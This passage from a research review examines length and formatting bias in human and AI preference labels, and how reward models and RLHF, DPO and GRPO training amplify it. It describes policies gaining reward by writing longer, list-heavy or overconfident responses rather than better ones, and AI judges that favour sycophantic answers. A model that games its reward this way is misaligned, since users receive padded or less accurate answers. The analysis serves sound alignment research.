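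The main experiments used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the references, so its ordinary answers win 50 percent of the time by definition. As a judge, GPT-4 did not simply reward word count. Answers pasted three times over won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details when their information mass was close to that of the ordinary answers. Answers to a prompt asking for thorough coverage won more often, and answers to a prompt asking for brevity won less often.

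People judged some of the same comparisons. They preferred the concise answer to the reference 10.81 percent of the time and the detailed answer 61.61 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced each reference with one in the same length range as the answer being judged, such as 0 to 200 words or 200 to 400, people preferred the concise answers 29.56 percent of the time and the detailed ones 56.02 percent.

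Matching the lengths thus roughly halved both the concise answers' disadvantage and the detailed answers' advantage. The match was loose, since a 40-word answer could be compared with a 190-word one. A shorter reference also contains less information, so the raters' length bias doesn't account for the whole reduction.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of what a reader gains, because an unnecessary fact can add as much entropy as a necessary one. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks only whether a tweet is offensive. People preferred the shorter reference answer, while GPT-4 chose a much longer one that the paper calls redundant. People want different amounts of information for different questions, which a single preference for information mass does not capture.

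### Lawyers and longer drafts

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated length from quality in another way, by making the worse response the longer one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions for each level set the depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. Then 51 practising lawyers compared the responses in pairs.

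The better response was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, but the lawyers picked the better response only 66.9 percent of the time, so they were not simply choosing the longer one. They also picked the better response little more often when the gap in length was larger, with 64.0 percent in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 percent in the quarter with the largest.

In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which response was longer. They kept each excellent response and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these comparisons, each matched to a pair that the same lawyer had judged before. The excellent response had won 70.3 percent of the original comparisons, but won only 43.7 percent when it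 was the shorter one.

A simple model splits the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66 percent of the advantage above chance was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part, and the 95 percent interval for this share runs from 43.5 to 94.2 percent.

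The same calculation in log-odds, the unit of the reward model's score, gives a weight of 0.56 to the difference in length and 0.30 to the difference in quality. On these pairs, the difference in length counted nearly twice as much as the difference in quality that the instructions produced.

This does not mean that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was a mistake. The split isolates the effect of length only if the rewrite changed nothing else, but a model with another 600 words to fill may add useful analysis. Good legal work often involves covering more exceptions and risks. Yang and colleagues make the same point and decline to call the whole effect a length bias.

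The lawyers' speed offers some support for the idea that they used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, even though half the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Each lawyer saw the same three responses in three different pairs, so later comparisons needed less reading. Still, Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the speed may come from rules of thumb such as favouring the longer response.

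### AI raters

Many preference labels now come from AI models, largely because these labels are cheap. A GPT-4 judgment cost Saito and colleagues about $0.05, one fifteenth of the estimated cost of a human judgment. If AI raters have a stronger length bias than people, a reward model could learn that bias faithfully and favor longer answers more strongly than any human rater does.

Saito and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare answers to three creative-writing prompts, using 100 answers per prompt from the same small model. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so they also compared GPT-4's choices with the human ones in the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who chose the longer text, but much less often with people who chose the shorter one.

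Their measure of this imbalance compares the rates of agreement in the two cases and is zero if the rates are equal. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5.

An imbalance of zero is too strict a standard, however, because a second person would probably fail to meet it too. The raters in the worked example choose the longer of two equally good responses 55.7 percent of the time. A second rater from this group would agree with the first 55.7 percent of the time when the first chose the longer response and 44.3 percent of the time when the first chose the shorter one, which is an imbalance of 0.114 between people with identical preferences. An AI judge that always gave the group's most likely choice would pick the longer response every time and have an imbalance of 1, even if it gave length the same weight as they do. HH-RLHF has only one human judgment per pair, so Saito and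 colleagues could not measure how well people agreed with each other.

In the human study in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by contrast, this version of GPT-4 preferred detailed answers about as strongly as people did. It chose the detailed answers 65.83 percent of the time and the concise ones 15.96 percent. Both figures are four or five points higher than the human ones, so the gap between them is about the same.

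People and models may differ more clearly on formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks more strongly than people did, and that it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. They then removed one feature at a time from existing responses and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. It preferred the version with bold text in 89.5 percent of pairs, with links in 87.25 percent and with a list in 75.75 percent. As with a reward model's win counts, a slight but consistent preference could produce rates this high. People did not judge the same pairs, so there is no human rate for comparison.

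The question raters are asked may also affect how strongly they favor length. UltraFeedback's labels come from separate GPT-4 scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and its preferred responses are only 13 percent longer than the rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 makes one overall choice, they are 36 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately draws attention away from format. But the datasets also contain different responses. AlpacaEval compares 258 models with GPT-4, whose reference answers average 363 words, so many of the long preferred responses may simply be answers from the stronger model.

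In a more recent measurement, the legal study used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent response over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good over the intermediate in 67 of 100. The better response was nearly always longer, so GPT-5.4 picked the longer response about two thirds of the time, much as the lawyers did. Only human judges took the test with reversed lengths, so the results don't show how much length itself influenced GPT-5.4's choices.

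Matching human choices may not be enough to make an AI rater good. *Style Outweighs Substance* introduced a large benchmark and found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Saito and colleagues suggest that AI judges may have learned their preferences from human choices. If so, a reward model trained on the judges' labels would learn the same preferences.

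### Error by whose standard?

Human raters give some weight to length, and differences between models do not fully explain this preference. How much of it is label error depends on what the labels were meant to record.

Rating errors are hardest to dispute when they involve facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Almost anyone who asks a factual question would be worse off with a false answer than a brief one. The study shows that such errors happen, but not what share of ordinary preference labels they affect.

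The lawyers in the legal study chose wrongly in 56.3 percent of the reversed pairs, judged by the level of quality that the instructions asked for. But nobody checked separately whether the longer rewrites were still worse. If the added analysis was useful, some of those choices were correct, because the requested level of quality no longer matched the actual quality. The length weight of 0.56 is best read as a rough upper limit on the label error in these pairs, with a wide margin around it.

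Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, so they know better than a hired annotator what they wanted. They also aren't paid a fixed amount per example, which would encourage them to hurry. Their preference for longer answers is an error only if they would choose differently after checking the answer or trying to use it, and votes cast right after reading do not show whether they would. In the regression, each unit of length is associated with about six extra votes in a hundred. Error could explain at most that many, and an unknown part of the increase reflects better answers.

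Saito and colleagues propose a different standard for an AI rater that stands in for people. They argue that it doesn't matter whether longer answers are more helpful, as long as the AI and the human reach the same conclusion. By this standard, only the AI's extra preference for length is an error, and the preference for length that humans share counts as correct. This is a reasonable test of a substitute rater, but it replaces the value concept with the rater-approval concept as the target.

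## Does training exaggerate the raters' preference for length?

Training can exaggerate raters' preference for length at two points. A reward model may give length more weight than they did, and policy training may then turn a modest weight into much longer responses.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison by showing the same counterfactual pairs to people and to reward models. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or validating their opinion) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), using 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions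 were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers, and three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference labels.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in their training data. However, the results differed greatly between features.

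| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models scored that version higher |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

The reward models showed no sign of exaggerating people's preference for lists. They favored lists about as much as people did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 percent of pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, but the two disagreed on 40.6 percent of pairs, so the similar totals came from different choices. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic response much more often, about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

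Reward models and people disagree most on jargon and vagueness, where they differ on more than half the pairs. The researchers made the vagueness judgments themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. They had chosen those questions because they thought a preference for vague answers would be a clear flaw, so they were hardly neutral judges.

Reward models tended to score the longer version higher, while people tended to choose the shorter one. After dropping pairs where the vote was a tie or fully split, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 89 left, and people chose the longer version in 30 of them. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so people's preference for the shorter version is unlikely to be chance. The correlation between length and choice was −0.09 for people and 0.67 for the reward models. A correlation depends on how much the lengths differ as well as on which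 version wins. The reward models' correlation was high even though the longer version won only 60.1 percent of the time, which suggests that they scored it higher mainly when it was much longer.

Counting wins makes a slight preference look stronger, but it does not reverse it. If all pairs are alike, single judges would have to choose the longer version about 39 percent of the time for majorities of three to choose it 33.7 percent of the time. A reward model that fitted those judges faithfully would give the longer version a lower score in most pairs. The four reward models gave it a higher score in most pairs, so they do not fit these judges.

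The judges did not agree closely with each other either. The reported agreement rate is 71.9 percent, counting a unanimous panel as 1 and a two-to-one panel as two thirds. That implies that only 14 of the 89 panels (16 percent) were unanimous, compared with 25 percent if three judges had picked between two answers at random. Some of the dissenting votes may have been for a tie, which was also an option. No reward model could have predicted these majorities well, so the disagreement on single pairs is weaker evidence than the overall difference in direction.

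### Who labelled the training data

A faithful fit matches the preferences of the raters who supplied the training labels, but the judges in this study were different people. For all but the vagueness study, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. These judges lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, and had to justify each choice in writing. Having to explain a choice may make people less swayed by length alone.

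Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the training labels came from.

| Part of the Skywork data | Pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

Another reward model, ArmoRM, therefore supplied most of the labels. In the Magpie data, a language model wrote five responses to each prompt and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The four reward models in the comparison were trained on a slightly later version of the collection, which leaves out about 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark. ArmoRM still labelled about 71 percent of that version.

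Even in the human share, not every pair reflects a person's judgment of which response was better. WildGuardMix records whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned these records into preferences by rule, marking refusals as better for harmful prompts and answers as better for harmless ones. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, about 9 percent of the later version, reflect people's ratings of how helpful each response was.

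ArmoRM selected most of the preferred responses in the Skywork data, though Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as chosen by humans. Their study shows that the reward models differ from a group of paid human judges. Testing whether the models also differ from their own raters requires a comparison with the training labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide part of that comparison, having examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Where only one response contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models favoured jargon in 47.5 percent of the counterfactual pairs, which is much closer to the labels' rate than to the 20.9 percent for the study's human participants. Most of the gap between the models and the participants on jargon was therefore already present in the labels, with no sign that training widened it.

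For lists, the label favoured the structured response in 65.5 percent of training pairs where only one response was structured, while the reward models favoured structure in 89.5 percent of the counterfactual pairs. That label share corresponds to a weight of about 0.64. A reward model that applied this weight consistently would score the structured version higher nearly every time, so counting wins could account for the whole increase.

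The evidence of over-reliance is better for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with their judges' preferences, which was close to zero or slightly negative. The reward models still favoured longer responses on the counterfactual pairs.

There is still a way for a faithful reward model to produce this result. A correlation of zero across all the data can hide a positive weight on length among answers of equal quality, because several parts of the collection contain long responses that are worse:

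- For harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the preferred response is a refusal, which is often shorter than a detailed answer.
- The rejected responses in OffsetBias look well formed but contain specific errors. Its makers designed them to counter biases such as the preference for length.
- About half the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, where a wrong solution can be as long as a right one.

A reward model could learn to recognise harmful content and errors and still favour longer answers to ordinary questions, as ArmoRM may have done when it labelled the data. Scoring the 100 length pairs with ArmoRM would test this. If its average predicted probability for the longer version matched that of the four reward models, those models would have learned their preference from its labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test ArmoRM.

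Human groups also differ in their preference for length. Chatbot Arena users modestly favored longer answers even after LMSYS controlled for each model's strength, while the Prolific judges preferred shorter answers to questions from the same website. The Arena answers also differed in content, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reward model can exceed one group's preference for length and match another's, so a claim that training exaggerates the preference has to specify the raters.

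### Rewriting twice to isolate length

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) developed the rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. It also tested the method on ArmoRM, so the results are relevant to the labels in the Skywork data.

The simplest way to measure how length affects a reward model's scores is to subtract the average score of short responses from that of long ones. This mixes the effect of length with everything else that distinguishes long responses, such as more detail or more careful writing. A better method is to have a language model rewrite each response at a different length and then compare the scores. But the rewriter changes more than the length. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects spelling mistakes even when instructed to change nothing else.

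Reber and colleagues illustrate the problem by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added spelling mistakes to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, which started with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to start with "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

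The same procedure applies to length. For a response $y$ that was originally long, the estimated effect is

$$r\big(x, \text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))\big) - r\big(x, \text{shorten}(y)\big)$$

and for one that was originally short, it is

$$r\big(x, \text{lengthen}(y)\big) - r\big(x, \text{shorten}(\text{lengthen}(y))\big)$$

Averaging over many responses gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length.

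To test the method on length, Reber and colleagues used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and treated its output as a reward. Length should have almost no effect on such a score. They then selected reviews to link length with positivity, strengthening the link until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the link strengthened, the effect of length estimated by simply comparing averages grew, but the estimate from rewriting twice stayed near zero.

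For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". The OffsetBias team had designed one of these models to have less length bias than an earlier one, but the improvement appeared smaller when measured by rewriting twice than by the simple comparison.

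ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for non-experts, illustrate the difference. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original answer and its first rewrite, by an average of 0.019. Between the two rewrites, the longer one scores higher five times out of eight, by an average of only 0.002. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting.

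The assumption about side effects is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer can remove facts that the rewriter cannot restore, so lengthening it again may add filler. In one example, the rewriter adds "it was quite a journey" to a remark about leaving the website Digg. A reward model that scores answers on their information would give this version little credit. Adding filler instead of information helps in measuring length bias, because a preference for extra information is not a bias. But the method may therefore understate how much reward models favour the long answers that people and chatbots actually write.

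Because Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote every answer twice, their figure of 60.1 percent already includes this correction, and it suggests a fairly weak preference. A reward model with a substantial, consistent weight on length would score the longer version higher in nearly every pair. If the score gaps follow a bell curve, a win rate of 60.1 percent means the average gap is about a quarter of the standard deviation. Other differences between the two versions affected the scores considerably more than the general preference for length.

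### How much of the reward gain came from length

Even a weak preference in the reward model can have a large effect on a policy trained against it. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured this effect by training a policy with PPO on each of three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The policies had 7 billion parameters, which makes them small and old by current standards.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
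|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To calculate the shares in the last row, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide, measured how much the average reward rose in each band after training, and averaged these gains over the bands. On WebGPT the total gain was 0.82 points, but the gain among responses of similar length was only 0.02, so almost all the improvement came from moving to longer responses.

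The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from after training were similar in length to those from before. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15.1 percent, still a small part of the gain. The share for Stack may be higher because the starting responses were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more.

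These results show how the policies earned their reward, but not that the reward models gave length too much weight. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the longer response won only 55.7 percent of the human comparisons. These figures can differ this much without any exaggeration. If a reward model could detect only length and fitted the 55.7 percent exactly, it would give length only a slight weight, but its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The high correlation shows that the WebGPT reward model learned little besides length, which fits with its modest accuracy of 61.5 percent on the human choices.

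A comparison with separate judges gives better evidence of exaggeration. A reward gain of 0.82 points implies that the trained policy's response should be preferred about 69 percent of the time, but the judges chose it 58 percent of the time. On Stack and RLCD, the gains imply rates of about 71 and 72 percent, but the actual rates were 58 and 63 percent. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators and had not labelled the training data, so some of the gap may reflect different preferences. Policy training also selects for responses that the reward model overrates, which would produce a gap even if the model fitted its training labels well.

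### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored what a response said:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training still penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often the judges preferred each policy's response to the starting model's, with the policy's average response length in brackets.

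| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did almost exactly as well as training on the learned rewards. But the judges did not only want longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight ordinary responses produced more text than training on length alone but won far less often, as the last row shows. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the responses became longer, but the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53 and 51 percent.

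On WebGPT, the learned reward produced responses nearly twice as long as the length formula did, and they scored two percentage points higher. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward during training, which reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 128. The judges chose these shorter responses over those from standard PPO 49 percent of the time, so about 100 tokens per response had raised the reward without making the judges more likely to choose the response. AI judges may have their own length bias, so people might have liked the extra text even less.

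Singhal and colleagues also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, subtracted points for length, and left long responses out of training. Some of these runs failed to improve the reward. In the others, responses were usually shorter than with standard PPO but always longer than the starting model's. The researchers therefore attribute the growth in length mainly to the reward models rather than PPO.

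### From a slight preference to a large change

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found larger increases in length from weaker preferences for it. In one task, summarising Reddit posts, the summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but policy training doubled the average length.

Another task used conversations with a helpful assistant. Lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After training, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists.

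The raters may have had a preference for lists that was too small to notice in those percentages but large enough to produce the list result. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting odds of a list by the exponential of the list's score advantage divided by $\beta$. Going from 8 percent to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 11.5, which takes an advantage of 0.24 points with $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model would learn that advantage faithfully from raters who chose the list 56 percent of the time when only one of two equally good responses had one. In a dataset where 8 percent of responses are lists, about 15 percent of pairs contain exactly one, so lists would make up about 8.9 percent of the preferred responses and 7.1 percent of the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, the difference would be half as large, and both figures would round to 8 percent.

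The experiment therefore does not show whether the reward models fit the labels inaccurately. A small fitting error could lead to the same policy as a small but real preference for length among the raters.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining reward models would help. They pretrained five copies of the same network from different random starting points, trained a reward model from each, and averaged their scores. Averaging removes errors that the models make independently. Policies trained on the average score were generally better, but they still doubled the length of their summaries and overused lists, because the individual reward models mostly had the same tendencies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. As the number of reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward, which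 includes any bias they share.

A tendency shared by the reward models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It must come from something they have in common, and they had the same labels, network design and training method. The result is consistent with both biased raters and an inductive bias towards length.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Raters compared summaries of ordinary length and slightly preferred the slightly longer ones. The reward models then had to score summaries twice as long, with few or no labels at that length. Raters who like one more sentence in a short summary may not want the summary to double in length. A reward model can therefore fit the raters' labels faithfully but rely too much on length when it scores the responses that the policy later writes.

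Separate evaluations support this. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2, a language model that had not trained on the preference labels, to compare trained policies with their starting models. In some runs, the trained policy did worse in these comparisons as it moved further from its starting model, even though the training reward kept rising. A larger reward model trained on the same labels showed less of this decline, presumably because it shared some of the training reward model's errors.

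In a third task, the reward measured whether a summary was factually consistent with the source text. Summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, probably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All three tasks used PPO for training, so PPO does not always lengthen responses, and reward models do not always come to favour long ones.

### Length from the training algorithm

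Other algorithms can affect length through their arithmetic. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that verbosity is common after DPO as well as after RLHF with a separate reward model. In DPO, the implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

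Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 for a response of 100 tokens and by 4 for one of 400. A uniform increase per token therefore favours the longer response in every pair. When the labels favour longer responses even slightly, such an increase can lower the loss without the policy learning anything about the responses' content.

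Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, can make responses longer even if the reward gives length no weight. It generates several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is positive if its score is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The original version then divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two poor responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 400, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.0025 in the long one, so training discourages the text of the long response less strongly. Among good responses, the division favours short ones, so a policy that often fails is more likely to drift towards longer responses than one that usually succeeds.

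A recent test of removing length from the reward also used GRPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports training a small Llama model against a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later series whose training data contained 26 million curated pairs. Some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses, but the policy also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

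The paper attributes the overconfidence to optimisation pressure moving from length to another feature that the reward model favours. The strength of the penalty may also have contributed. On the log-odds scale, 4 points corresponds to choosing the shorter of two otherwise equal responses 98 percent of the time. None of the human raters studied so far preferred length strongly enough to need a correction that large, so the penalty probably removed useful text along with the padding.

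## Does the bias follow when the labels are changed?

The length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* changed the reward during policy training and left the labels unchanged. Researchers can also intervene earlier, by changing the labels and training a new reward model on them. This is a stronger test than a correlation, which could have several causes. If the network and training method stay the same, any change in the reward model's length bias must come from the data.

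Both explanations predict that the bias will change somewhat when the labels do. Even a reward model that over-relies on length does so because length helps it predict the labels, so it should rely on length less once length no longer helps. The explanations differ on how much the bias should change, since under a faithful fit it would change as much as the labels did.

### Balancing the lengths

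Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets so that length no longer predicted the label. They grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, the preferred response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly discarded the surplus pairs. In the balanced data, always picking the longer response matches the label about half the time.

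They then trained new reward models and measured the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt. The table also includes a second change to the data, which added off-topic responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, off-topic pairs added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
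| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, off-topic pairs added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing the data made the correlation with length slightly negative, so the original correlation depended on the imbalance. After balancing, accuracy on WebGPT was 52.6 percent, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a test set of about 1,600 pairs.

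Results were better on Stack, where the balanced reward model was right 61.9 percent of the time while relying almost not at all on length. The policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 for the standard policy, which was trained with the original reward model. The AI judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57 percent of the time.

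Part of the lost accuracy may come from having less data. Balancing discards at least the difference between the number of pairs won by the longer response and the number won by the shorter one, which is 11 percent of pairs on WebGPT, 19 percent on Stack and 26 percent on RLCD. Also, if the test pairs kept their original imbalance, length still helped predict the winner on the test, and a reward model that ignored length didn't benefit from that.

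RLCD is the exception, because its correlation hardly moved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length bias may be harder to remove there. The reward model may have kept using length although length no longer predicted the labels, which would be a clear case of misfit. But relying on length would then raise the training loss, and the model's 73.1 percent accuracy shows that it had learned to predict the labels from something else.

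The way RLCD creates its labels suggests another explanation. One response in each pair was generated under an instruction to be unhelpful, so the reward model had to learn to tell willing answers from deliberately poor ones. Willing answers may engage with the question and go into detail. Among eight new responses to one prompt, the more detailed ones would usually be longer, so the scores would correlate with length even if the reward model gave length itself no weight. Rewriting the responses to change only their length would distinguish the two explanations, but Singhal and colleagues did not run that test.

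Another reward model, trained on Anthropic's labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, gave scores that correlated with length at about −0.3, and training a policy against it did not make responses longer. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so a reward model can learn to favour short responses when the preferred responses in its training data tend to be short.

### Balanced labels can penalise length

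Balancing makes length unrelated to the label, but length is still related to quality if better answers really are longer.

Take the earlier example of raters who ignore length and choose the better of two responses 85 percent of the time, with the better response also being the longer one in 80 percent of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, the raters' choices would be:

| | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
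|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 68 | 12 |
| Shorter response is better | 3 | 17 |

The longer response wins 71 times and the shorter one 29 times, so balancing discards 42 of the 71 pairs that the longer response won. In the pairs that remain, the better response wins 93 percent of the time if it is the shorter one, but only 70 percent of the time if it is the longer one. The raters had no length bias, yet their balanced labels now penalise length, with a weight of

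$$-\ln(71/29) \approx -0.90$$

A reward model that could detect quality would learn this penalty faithfully. One that could detect only length would give it no weight.

In general, balancing takes the weight the raters gave to length and subtracts the log-odds that the longer response wins, which are 0.229 for WebGPT. This is the right correction only if the longer answers' whole advantage was label error. If they won partly because they were better, balancing overcorrects.

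Singhal and colleagues added off-topic pairs to the dataset without discarding anything. For each pair, they took a response that a rater had rejected and marked it as better than a response to a completely different prompt. These pairs enlarged the dataset by a quarter. The correlation with length fell on all three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On WebGPT, the resulting policy averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked its answers about equally well.

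The added pairs probably favoured shorter responses a little, because the off-topic responses had all won their original comparisons and winners tend to be longer. But the added pairs also trained the reward model to check whether an answer fits the question. If the model had been using length as a stand-in for quality, this training would make it rely on length less.

### A strong bias from a few hundred pairs

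Zhang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding a bias on purpose. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4's scores for the two responses differed clearly, and deleted every pair containing the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in that format, always marking the formatted version as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture and tested it on 200 more pairs that differed only in format.

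| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A dose of 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs, and 0.70 percent is at most about 500. The response is large for so little data, and it may look like exaggeration.

The reward model scored the list version higher in 77.5 percent of the 200 test pairs, a weaker preference for lists than the labels showed. Every training pair that contained a list favoured it, so a model that fitted the labels perfectly would score the list version higher in all 200 test pairs. The share of biased pairs in the whole dataset is a poor guide to what a faithful reward model should learn about lists, because the other pairs contained no lists.

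The experiment shows that a network can learn a format preference from very few examples, but not whether it learns format more easily than quality. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, which never happens in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison with 100 pairs whose responses were identical except for, say, a factual error, with the correct version always marked as better.

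In the first row of the table, the reward model favoured bold text in 57.5 percent of 200 test pairs, although its preference data contained no bold text. A preference that small could nearly be chance, but policies trained with this reward model also used more bold text and lists than before. The Llama model had already been trained as a chatbot and used both formats heavily, so some of the preference may have come from that earlier training instead of the labels.

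In a separate run with no pairs deleted, the reward model scored the bold version higher 89 percent of the time and the list version higher 92.5 percent of the time. Deleting every pair that contained either format brought both figures to about 50 percent but removed 57 percent of the data. Accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response, fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent.

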